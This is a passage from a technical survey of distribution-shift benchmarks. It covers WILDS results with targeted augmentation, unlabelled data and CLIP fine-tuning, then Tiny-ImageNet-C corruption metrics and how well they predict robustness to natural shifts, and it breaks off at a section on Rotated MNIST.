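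Gao and colleagues argue that robustness to a new environment requires prior knowledge, because a handful of training environments is not enough to tell which differences matter. They therefore don't present their method as a source of general robustness. They divide the features of an input by whether they vary between environments and whether they help to predict the label. Stain colour varies between hospitals but does not help. Cancer stage also varies between the training hospitals, but it is related to what tumours look like, so features connected with it help. A targeted augmentation randomises only the features that vary and do not help.

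They support this argument with a linear model in which each environment has its own randomly drawn characteristics. Suppose there are $D$ training environments with unlimited examples from each, and $p$ features that vary between environments, of which $k$ are useful. Let $C$ be the extra error, on new environments, of a model that ignores all $p$ features, compared with the best possible linear model. Then the expected extra error of each kind of training is

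$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no augmentation:}&\quad \ge C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)\quad\text{if } D<p,\\
\text{randomise all } p \text{ features:}&\quad = C,\\
\text{randomise only the useless ones:}&\quad O\!\left(\frac{\log D}{D}\right)\quad\text{if } D \text{ is large enough compared with } k.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line explains why more slides from the same three hospitals may not help. With few environments, useful and useless features are entangled, and only more environments can separate them. The second line is a warning against methods that try to remove every difference between environments, since they also remove useful differences.

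The theory applies less well to Camelyon17 than the experiment does, because the condition in the third line requires at least 29 training environments, even with a single useful feature, and Camelyon17 has three. Targeted augmentation may well help with three hospitals anyway, since it helped outside the theorems' range in Gao and colleagues' simulations, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

iWildCam, with 243 training cameras, is a better match. Its targeted augmentation cuts the animal out of a photograph and pastes it onto a background from another camera. Macro F1 on new cameras rose from 30.2 to 34.7 when any background would do, and to 36.5 when the background had to come from a camera that had also photographed that species. The standard errors are 0.5 or less. The extra 1.8 points suggest that habitat is useful information, as elephants do not turn up in Guatemalan forests. But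 the gain was much smaller than on Camelyon17, and the best of the other methods already reached 33.3. No single nuisance seems to explain the drop on new cameras in the way that staining explains the drop at a new hospital.

### Unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

Labelling images from a new hospital or camera is expensive, but unlabelled ones are often plentiful. For WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets. They left out Py150, because the next token in a program is always known, and RxRx1, because images of treated cells rarely come without a record of the treatment.

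They tested three families of methods:

- Domain-invariant methods (CORAL and DANN) penalise differences between a network's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled examples.
- Self-training methods (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) train a network on its own predictions for the unlabelled examples.
- Self-supervised methods pretrain on a task that needs no labels. SwAV learns to put different distorted versions of an image in the same cluster, and masked language modelling learns to fill in missing words.

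The table compares ERM with whichever of these methods scored best on the test data, which slightly favours them over ERM. For the first four datasets, ERM and the other methods all use data augmentation. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Dataset | Source of the unlabelled data | ERM | Best method with unlabelled data | ERM if those data had labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Test hospital | 82.0 (7.4) | SwAV, 91.4 (2.0) | – |
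| FMoW | Test years | 34.8 (1.5) | Noisy Student, 37.8 (0.6) | 58.7 (1.4) |
| iWildCam | 3,215 other cameras | 32.2 (1.2) | Noisy Student, 32.1 (0.7) | 44.0 (2.3) |
| PovertyMap | Test countries | 0.49 (0.06) | SwAV, 0.45 (0.05) | – |
| GlobalWheat | Test sessions | 50.5 (1.7) | Noisy Student, 49.3 (3.7) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Test scaffolds | 28.3 (0.1) | Noisy Student, 27.5 (0.1) | – |
| CivilComments | Other comments | 66.6 (1.6) | Pseudo-Label, 66.9 (2.6) | 69.4 (0.6) |
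| Amazon | Test reviewers | 54.2 (0.8) | Masked language modelling, 53.9 (0.7) | 56.4 (0.8) |

Only Camelyon17 and FMoW show a clear gain. The two methods that succeeded there, SwAV and Noisy Student, rely heavily on data augmentation. On Camelyon17 this includes colour changes, which probably teach the network to tolerate new stains, much as stain colour jitter does. Both methods also train on unlabelled patches from the test hospital, though not the ones in the test set. SwAV therefore reached its 91.4% on domain adaptation, an easier problem than the one on which Gao and colleagues reached 90.5%.

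Other methods made performance worse. On Camelyon17, DANN fell to 68.4% and Pseudo-Label to 67.7%. The same implementations, except for CORAL, beat ERM on a standard test that goes from photographs to sketches, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch, which scored 71.0%, suffers because it trains on its own predictions from the start, when many of them are wrong. Noisy Student, by contrast, first trains a model on the labelled data and only then uses its predictions.

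The last column shows the effect of labelling the same examples. On iWildCam, labels for the other cameras' photographs would raise macro F1 by about 12 points, but the methods produced no gain without them. On FMoW, labels from the test years would add about 24 points in the worst region, while Noisy Student gained three without them. On Amazon, labels for more than 250,000 reviews by the test reviewers would add only about two points, so no method using unlabelled reviews could be expected to help this model much.

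On CivilComments, ERM scores 66.6% on the worst group here without unlabelled data, compared with 56.0% in the original paper. The main change is that training now gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, which lowers average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%.

### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

WILDS's default image models mostly start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. CLIP was pretrained on a far larger and more varied set of images. Without fine-tuning, CLIP does badly on both iWildCam and FMoW, but after fine-tuning it does better than the default models.

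*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning ViT-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP. Its own method, SAE-FT, splits CLIP's internal representation of an image into many separate features and penalises training that switches on features that were previously off. This is meant to let the model learn the new task without losing what it learned before fine-tuning.

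*Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) uses test-time adaptation to adjust CLIP to a new camera or region. A second network takes a few unlabelled images from that camera or region, 16 in the standard setting for iWildCam, and computes a small adjustment to CLIP's weights. CLIP then uses the adjusted weights for all remaining images from the same camera or region.

| Model | iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | FMoW, worst region (accuracy) |
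|---|---|---|
| Default model, ERM with augmentation | 32.2 (1.2) | 34.8 (1.5) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, not fine-tuned | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, SAE-FT | 38.1 (1.6) | 42.8 (0.5) |
| CLIP, Proposal2Adapter | 39.2 (0.8) | 46.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ordinary fine-tuning | 43.5 (0.7) | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, with pasted backgrounds | 45.5 (0.3) | – |

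The last two rows come from Gao and colleagues, whose brackets contain standard errors.

On iWildCam, the size of the pretrained model has mattered more than the fine-tuning method. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 adds about eight points, while the two 2026 methods improve on ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 by 2.5 and about 4 points. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* lists 46.0 for the fine-tuning method FLYP on a large CLIP model, in an entry dated December 2022. Neither 2026 result with ViT-B/16 reaches that score. Kamakshidasan and colleagues also tried their method on ViT-L/14, where it scores lower than an earlier method, L2C.

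Bigger models also score higher on familiar cameras. ViT-L/14 with ordinary fine-tuning scores 55.6 on cameras from the training set and 43.5 on new ones, compared with 47.0 and 31.0 for the original ERM model. The score on new cameras rose by 12.5 points, but the gap shrank by only about four, from 16.0 to 12.1. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from recognising animals better in general, and a smaller part from coping better with unfamiliar cameras.

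Staying close to the original CLIP doesn't always help. WiSE-FT, which averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, works well on shifts between kinds of ImageNet pictures. But on iWildCam, even with the best weighting of the two, it scores 33.1, while ordinary fine-tuning scores 35.6. CLIP's original weights hold little that is useful for this task, so there is little to preserve. On FMoW, a simple penalty on any change to CLIP's representation scores 42.8%, the same as the more elaborate SAE-FT.

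To test whether Proposal2Adapter benefits from the new camera's images or only from its training procedure, Kamakshidasan and colleagues gave it images from the wrong environment and compared the scores. The right images helped more as the training cameras became more numerous and varied. With four images, the method kept about 97% of the score it had with 16.

On FMoW, Proposal2Adapter reaches 46.5% accuracy in the worst region and 59.0% overall. DA-MergeLoRA, an earlier method that combines adjustments learned from each training environment, is more accurate in the worst region but less accurate overall. Both fall well short of the 58.7% that the default model reaches in the worst region when trained with labels from the test years. Those labels remove the shift in time, so pretraining has not made up for the lack of recent training images from the region.

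Some recent papers are harder to place in this sequence because they do not use the official scores. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports accuracy on iWildCam instead of macro F1. It also describes FMoW's training set as more than 340,000 images from 45 countries and its test set as images from 17 other countries, whereas the WILDS version is much smaller and splits the images by year, not by country.

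### The leaderboard

WILDS has an official leaderboard for comparing such results on the same terms. The organisers decided from the beginning to list new training algorithms separately from submissions that change the network or add pretraining data, so that a method using a default network would not be ranked against CLIP. The leaderboard gained a track for methods that use unlabelled data when Koh (2021) announced that data in *WILDS v2.0 Release*. The organisers ask developers to choose their settings on the validation environments and keep the test environments for the final result. They also encourage developers to report in-distribution scores, so that readers can see whether a method handles the shift better or is simply a better classifier.

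The software behind the leaderboard has changed little in recent years. WILDS's *Get started* page still lists version 2.0.0, from December 2021, as the latest. As of spring 2025, the code had last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. The repository was still open and its instructions still invited submissions. The release history suggests occasional maintenance at most, although WILDS's contact page describes the project as "under active development". Having few changes keeps earlier and later results comparable, an advantage noted on WILDS's home page.

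The format has also remained in use since the period of active development. MillionTrees, a newer benchmark for finding trees in aerial images, has adopted it, and its *Submissions* page invites researchers to resubmit other people's methods because better tuning may improve them.

### Where little has changed

For the remaining datasets, a flat score can mean that people tried and failed or that few people tried. On PovertyMap, GlobalWheat, OGB-MolPCBA and Amazon, it mostly means that people tried and failed. Sagawa and colleagues tuned two to five methods on each, and none beat ERM. Amazon has the least room for improvement, as the small benefit of extra labels shows.

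Results on the other three datasets reflect both the difficulty of the task and a lack of suitable tools. Data augmentation, the most successful technique elsewhere, is poorly developed for molecular graphs. PovertyMap's images have seven channels, some of them invisible to the eye, while CLIP takes ordinary colour images. Kamakshidasan and colleagues therefore used only three channels. They also used only one of the five selections of countries, and for both reasons their results are not comparable with the official score. For GlobalWheat, Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation because cropping an image can cut off the boxes around the wheat heads. Software that adjusts the boxes along with the image is common in object detection, so this was a limit of their experiment and not of the task.

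Neglect is a more likely explanation for RxRx1 and Py150. Sagawa and colleagues left both out of their experiments, and neither Gao and colleagues nor the two 2026 papers on CLIP report tests on them. Wizwand's *WILDS-RxRx1* page lists only nine results, with a best accuracy of 31.2%, compared with ERM's original 29.9%. Near-perfect scores in the earlier competition suggest that there is room to improve, though that competition used fuller data. A short list is only weak evidence that few people have tried, because Wizwand's lists are clearly incomplete. Its *OGB-MolPCBA* page lists seven results, and the best, 27.2, is lower than the 28.3 that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ERM.

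Training time may be part of the reason. WILDS estimates that one ERM run on a single GPU takes two hours for Camelyon17, 9.5 for Py150, 11 for RxRx1 and 15 for OGB-MolPCBA. But GlobalWheat also takes only two hours, and progress on it has not been comparable. Camelyon17 is also an ordinary image classification task, so researchers can apply almost any new image method to it without modification.

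## What does Tiny-ImageNet-C test, and does it predict robustness to other shifts?

Tiny-ImageNet-C tests whether a classifier can still name the object in a photograph after software adds noise, blur, fog or some other damage. Each type of damage is called a corruption, and its strength, on a scale from 1 to 5, is called its severity. Because the shift is artificial, researchers can tell which change causes the errors. That is often impossible with a WILDS dataset, where environments differ in many ways at once.

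Robustness to artificial corruptions may not extend to natural shifts. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, the full-size version of the dataset. Methods that do well on ImageNet-C also tend to do better on real blurry photographs, and some do better on paintings and cartoons. These methods help much less with changes of place or content, such as photographs of shopfronts in a new country.

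### The images and the corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions belong to four families, each with one extra corruption for researchers to use as validation data. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released smaller versions, including Tiny-ImageNet-C, which is made from Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs of 200 classes of object.

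| Family | Standard corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Many of these corruptions imitate a particular real-world fault. Impulse noise scatters coloured pixels across the image, as data transmission errors can. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and spatter looks like rain or mud on the lens. Elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image, has no obvious everyday cause. Where possible, the software also varies each corruption between images, so the fog, for example, is different in each photograph.

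Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. The benchmark includes every type and severity equally, although heavy frost on a lens is surely rarer than a slight change in brightness. A score on it therefore does not estimate accuracy on the damaged photographs a real camera would produce.

Every corrupted image keeps the label of the original, so the shift is a covariate shift by design, but some labels may be impossible to recover from the corrupted image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and they did not measure how many images people can still recognise. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore unknown, and probably well below 100% for small images at severity 5.

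### Mean corruption error

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the percentage of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the sum over the five severities by the same sum for a reference model:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}} .$$

For ImageNet-C, the reference model is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Suppose a classifier's errors on zoom blur are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, which add up to 250, and the reference model's errors add up to 395. The classifier's corruption error is then 250/395, or 63%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 standard corruptions, and lower is better.

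Dividing by AlexNet's error puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness changes the final score 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise.

A classifier can lower its mCE just by becoming better at recognising objects in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

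$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\big)} .$$

If the classifier in the example has a clean error of 20% and the reference classifier has one of 43%, the relative error is $(250-100)/(395-215)$, or 83%. A second classifier with the same errors on corrupted images but a clean error of 10% has a relative error of 111%, which is worse even though this classifier is more accurate on clean images. The relative error measures how much accuracy a model loses on corrupted images, so it isn't enough on its own to decide which model to use.

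The two scores give different accounts of progress in the years after AlexNet.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, almost all the improvement on corrupted images came from higher overall accuracy. The last two networks also lose less accuracy when images are corrupted.

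AlexNet's published errors apply only to the full-size dataset, which has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich give no equivalent errors for Tiny-ImageNet-C and write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong. With that baseline, the classifier in the example would score 250/500, or 50%, instead of 63%. An mCE on Tiny-ImageNet-C is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names its reference model. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting plain accuracy.

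### File format and image size

How researchers store the images can also affect the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich save ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight compression damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, instead apply the corruptions in memory just before testing. They warn that this can change the results, especially for corruptions that affect fine detail. Small differences between papers may come from this choice rather than the methods.

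Image size can also affect measured robustness. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) tested models on images rescaled to several sizes. Choosing the best size considerably improved accuracy on some robustness datasets, but on ImageNet-C the best size was often the one used in training. They attribute this to ImageNet-C images already being cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging them adds no information. Tiny-ImageNet-C images have only about a twelfth as many pixels, so blur and pixelation are applied to images that already have little detail. A given severity may therefore not be equally hard in the two datasets.

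### Two ways to use the dataset

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well classifiers handle corruptions they have not seen before. People do this easily, for example when they look at a photograph with a new Instagram filter. Under the original protocol, researchers should therefore not train on the benchmark's corruptions, but they may use other distortions, such as uniform noise, and standard augmentations, such as cropping and mirroring. Those who do train on the test corruptions should say so clearly.

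Zhang and colleagues changed this rule because ARM needs many training environments. The 19 corruptions at five severities give 95 environments, which they divide into three parts.

| Part | Corruptions at all five severities | Corruptions at some severities | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Gaussian noise, shot noise, defocus blur, glass blur, zoom blur, snow, frost, brightness, contrast, pixelation | Spatter and JPEG compression at severities 1 to 3 | 10 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 56 |
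| Validation | Speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation | Two environments of spatter or JPEG compression at severity 4 or 5 | 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 |
| Test | Impulse noise, motion blur, fog, elastic transformation | The other two such environments | 4 × 5 + 2 = 22 |

Spatter and JPEG compression at severities 4 and 5 make four environments, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify which two are in the test set. The training set has 2,000 images from each environment, or 112,000 in all. The evaluation randomly samples 3,000 of the 10,000 images in each test environment. At about 28% accuracy, this sample size gives a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points in a single run, which matters when the score is accuracy in the worst environment.

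The original protocol measures whether a classifier trained without these corruptions can withstand them, while the ARM protocol measures whether training on some corruptions helps with others. A result under one protocol is not evidence about the other, even when both papers use the name Tiny-ImageNet-C.

The ARM protocol also lacks an in-distribution score. None of its environments contains clean images, and Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only on the test corruptions. ERM's accuracy averages 41.4% over the 22 test environments and is 19.3% in the worst one. Some of its errors must occur because 200 classes are hard to tell apart in tiny images, some because the corruption destroyed information, and some because the corruption was absent from training. Only the last group is due to the shift, and measuring it would take a test-to-test comparison.

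Adapting to test images helps, but it raises average accuracy only slightly. Batch-normalisation adaptation raises ERM's average accuracy from 41.4% to 42.8% and its worst-group accuracy from 19.3% to 23.9%. ARM-BN reaches 44.9% and 27.7%. However, published scores on this dataset conflict.

On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes and the same split of corruptions, batch-normalisation adaptation alone adds 9.6 points to the average. A method's measured benefit can therefore vary widely under the same corruptions. The networks also differed. Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10-C model from scratch but started the Tiny-ImageNet-C model from pretrained weights, and the pretraining data may have included some of the same photographs.

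### How new are the test corruptions?

Twenty of the 22 test environments contain one of four corruption types that are absent from training, but these types look less new than their names suggest. Models tested on impulse noise have already trained on Gaussian and shot noise, and models tested on motion blur have already trained on defocus, glass and zoom blur. Fog resembles other weather effects and also reduces contrast, which is a training corruption. Elastic transformation seems the least familiar of the four, although glass blur also moves pixels within small areas.

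Training a classifier on one corruption does not necessarily help it with another from the same family. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other blurs. Experiments are needed to determine whether two corruptions are similar for a classifier.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, examined it with a measure from their earlier paper, *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021). They express accuracy on a corruption as a share of accuracy on clean images. Let $g_{i\to j}$ be the improvement in this share on corruption $j$ after training on corruption $i$. The overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is

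$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{g_{1\to 2}}{g_{2\to 2}}+\frac{g_{2\to 1}}{g_{1\to 1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. Suppose training on Gaussian noise helps with impulse noise 60% as much as training on impulse noise does, and the reverse figure is 80%. The overlap would then be the average, 0.7.

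Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for every pair among 40 corruptions and sorted the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, changes in lighting, colour distortions and fine-grained damage such as noise. They then tested 21 existing models on all 40. The accuracy drops on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both belonged to the same group and 0.10 when they belonged to different groups. A model that withstands one type of blur therefore tends to withstand others, but its robustness to blur barely predicts how it handles changes in colour.

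This suggests that the 22 test environments provide much less independent evidence than 22 unrelated ones would. They include only five or six types of corruption, and different severities of one type are probably even more closely related than different types within a group. A stricter test of domain generalisation would leave a whole group out of training, for instance by training without noise and testing on every kind of noise. The existing split mostly measures whether a model can handle corruptions related to those it was trained on, which is useful but easier than handling entirely unfamiliar ones.

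### Augmentations that resemble the test

The original protocol bans training on the test corruptions, but researchers can still train on images that look much like them. Mintun and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with motion blur. None of their training augmentations included blur, but some overlaid several slightly shifted copies of the same picture, which looks like blur. Models trained with these overlays did much better on motion blur than a model trained on clean images, while models trained with colour changes did no better.

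To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues run images through a network that had only ordinary training and record its last hidden layer. For a transformation $t$, they average the change it causes in that layer:

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's internal representation of image $x$. The "minimal sample distance" between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect $\bar\phi_c$ to that of the closest augmentation in a large random sample $A$:

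$$d=\min_{a\in A}\ \big\lVert \phi(a)-\bar\phi_c\big\rVert .$$

The formula uses the closest sample rather than the average one because a few relevant examples can be enough. In a test where training images had either impulse noise or motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations as augmentations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, models tended to have lower error when their augmentations were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6 between distance and error. Brightness was one of the exceptions, possibly because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

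If augmentation methods succeed on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions, they should do worse on corruptions they don't resemble. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C to form ImageNet-C̄. They matched its difficulty to ImageNet-C for a model with standard augmentation, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at how other augmentation methods performed. The table shows how many percentage points each method takes off the standard ResNet-50's error, which is 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄.

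| Augmentation | What it does to training images | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Applies combinations of transformations chosen by an automated search | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints images in the style of artworks | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise to square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | Blends several simple transformations at random | 8.9 | 5.3 |
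| ANT | Adds noise that a second network learns to make difficult | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | Passes images through networks with deliberately disturbed weights | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Combines the two | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method loses part of its gain on the new set, though the amount varies widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain on the new set, while AugMix keeps more than half. ANT and the two versions of DeepAugment each gain more than nine points in the first column, but their gains are less exact because their training settings differed from the baseline's.

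The new corruptions do not seem harder in general, since five other models whose robustness came mainly from their design or training data showed no consistent increase in error. But the new set has only ten corruptions, which is still few enough for one or two to decide a comparison. When Mintun and colleagues recalculated the averages without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were almost level with the baseline.

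Mintun and colleagues consider the four extra corruptions too similar to the main 15 to test whether a method will handle unfamiliar corruptions, which weakens the case for using them as validation data. Three of the four make up most of the validation set in the ARM protocol. Validation data that resemble the test data are convenient for choosing a checkpoint, but the resulting test score may overstate robustness to other kinds of corruption.

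The warning still applies to current research. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness that brings consistent improvements. Those improvements are real on the benchmarks researchers used, but how far they extend beyond them depends on how many kinds of damage the augmentations cover. On this evidence, a broad mixture such as AugMix is a safer choice than one kind of noise.

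### From artificial to natural shifts

In a natural shift, the test images are unmodified pictures collected under different conditions. Four groups of researchers have examined whether ImageNet-C predicts performance on such images, and their findings appear to conflict.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, carried out the largest comparison, with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They first removed the effect of general accuracy. A model that scores 90% on ordinary images and 76% on shifted ones has higher shifted accuracy than a model that scores 80% and 75%, but it loses 14 points where the other loses five. To separate the two qualities, Taori and colleagues plotted shifted against ordinary accuracy for 78 standard models. After a rescaling of both axes the points lie close to a straight line,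 a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Effective robustness is the distance above it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted images, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of two points.

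Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness to corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating the original ImageNet collection process as closely as possible. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was only 0.24, so one measure explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models were much more robust to corruptions than the trend predicts but no better than the trend on ImageNetV2. The study's other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several of them, and it helped only a little.

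Some corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, were better predictors of robustness to natural shifts than others. But training on either one did not make models substantially more robust to differences between datasets, so a corruption that is a fair indicator of robustness may not be a good way to train for it.

Djolonga and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 39 models and 23 robustness measures. They tested whether each measure helped distinguish 12 model families once ImageNet accuracy was known. Measures derived from ImageNet images, including ImageNet-C, added very little. This test is indirect, since a measure could fail to separate families and still predict which model will work best on new data. More generally, the robustness scores all ranked the models similarly. A model with a good ImageNet-C score will probably do well on other datasets too, but mostly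 because it is a good classifier.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed an early version of Taori and colleagues' argument. They collected 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger networks, pretraining and varied augmentation, also helped on the photographs. DeepAugment combined with AugMix did best on both, although neither augmentation uses ImageNet-C's corruptions. With only 1,000 photographs, an error rate has a standard error of around 1.5 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the agreement across methods.

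The benefit did not extend to all of their other datasets. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, DeepAugment with AugMix cut ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images, which had greatly helped on ImageNet-C, lowered it only to 62.8%. On photographs of shopfronts, a model trained on North American images had an error of 27.2% on North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On pictures of clothing from new angles and distances, no method did much better than expected from its accuracy on familiar pictures.

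The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, so both groups agree that the method helps on that dataset. They disagree mainly about which natural shifts to generalise from. Blurry photographs and paintings differ from ordinary photographs in texture and fine detail, which most corruptions also change. French shopfronts differ in architecture, which noise and blur cannot imitate.

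ImageNetV2 is an unusual case because its images look much like the originals. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that most of the accuracy drop on it comes from a statistical bias in how its makers selected the images. If so, the low correlation of 0.24 may be due as much to ImageNetV2 as to the corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues proposed the same explanation for the conflict, that robustness carries over when the artificial and natural changes are similar by their distance measure. They did not test this on natural images, but it fits the pattern across these datasets.

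Laugros and colleagues later obtained much higher correlations. For 21 models, they compared the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-C with the drop on five natural test sets. They also generated 1,000 alternative benchmarks, all with three corruptions from each of their six groups.

| Natural test set | Correlation with ImageNet-C | Average correlation with balanced benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
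| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles and in unusual places) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ImageNetV2 (a repeat of the ImageNet collection) | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The correlation for ImageNetV2 is 0.86 in Laugros and colleagues' study but 0.24 in Taori and colleagues' study, probably in large part because the two measure robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy, and more accurate models tend to lose less on both datasets. They state that their models have comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt with extra pretraining data. Some of the 0.86 may therefore reflect general accuracy, whose effect Taori and colleagues deliberately removed.

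The advantage of the balanced benchmarks is plausible but small. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.11, more than twice the difference between the two means. The comparisons within the study are more persuasive, because they average over many benchmarks of the same size. The mean correlation was 0.67 with six corruptions from two groups and 0.72 with one from each of the six groups. Overrepresenting some groups lowered the correlation. A benchmark with several kinds of noise and blur but few other changes is therefore likely to be a worse guide than you would expect from its number of corruptions.

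Robustness to a corruption can also carry over to a different task. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) applied the 15 standard corruptions to object detection and to segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. When the pretrained features stayed fixed, ANT and an enhanced version of DeepAugment retained their robustness well on both tasks. This is encouraging for new applications with the same kinds of corruption, but it does not address other shifts.

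These findings may not carry over directly to Tiny-ImageNet-C under the ARM protocol, because the four studies of natural shifts tested ImageNet-scale models whose weights stayed fixed during testing, whereas ARM adapts to the test images. In the standard ARM evaluation, each batch of up to 50 images shares one corruption at one severity, so the batch provides a clear signal of what has changed. Zhang and colleagues showed that adaptation also works when images arrive one at a time, and that about 25 are enough to come close to full accuracy, but those images still share a corruption. A real camera would usually produce a mix of sharp, blurred, dark and noisy photographs. Statistics computed over such a mix may not match any of the images well, so adaptation could help less than it does on Tiny-ImageNet-C.

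## What does Rotated MNIST test?

Rotated MNIST changes only the angle of handwritten digits, whereas Tiny-ImageNet-C corrupts photographs in 19 ways. Researchers have used the name "Rotated MNIST" for many different datasets. The version used alongside WILDS, Tiny-ImageNet-C and FEMNIST measures how well a classifier handles angles that are rare in the training data rather than absent from it.

### One name, several datasets

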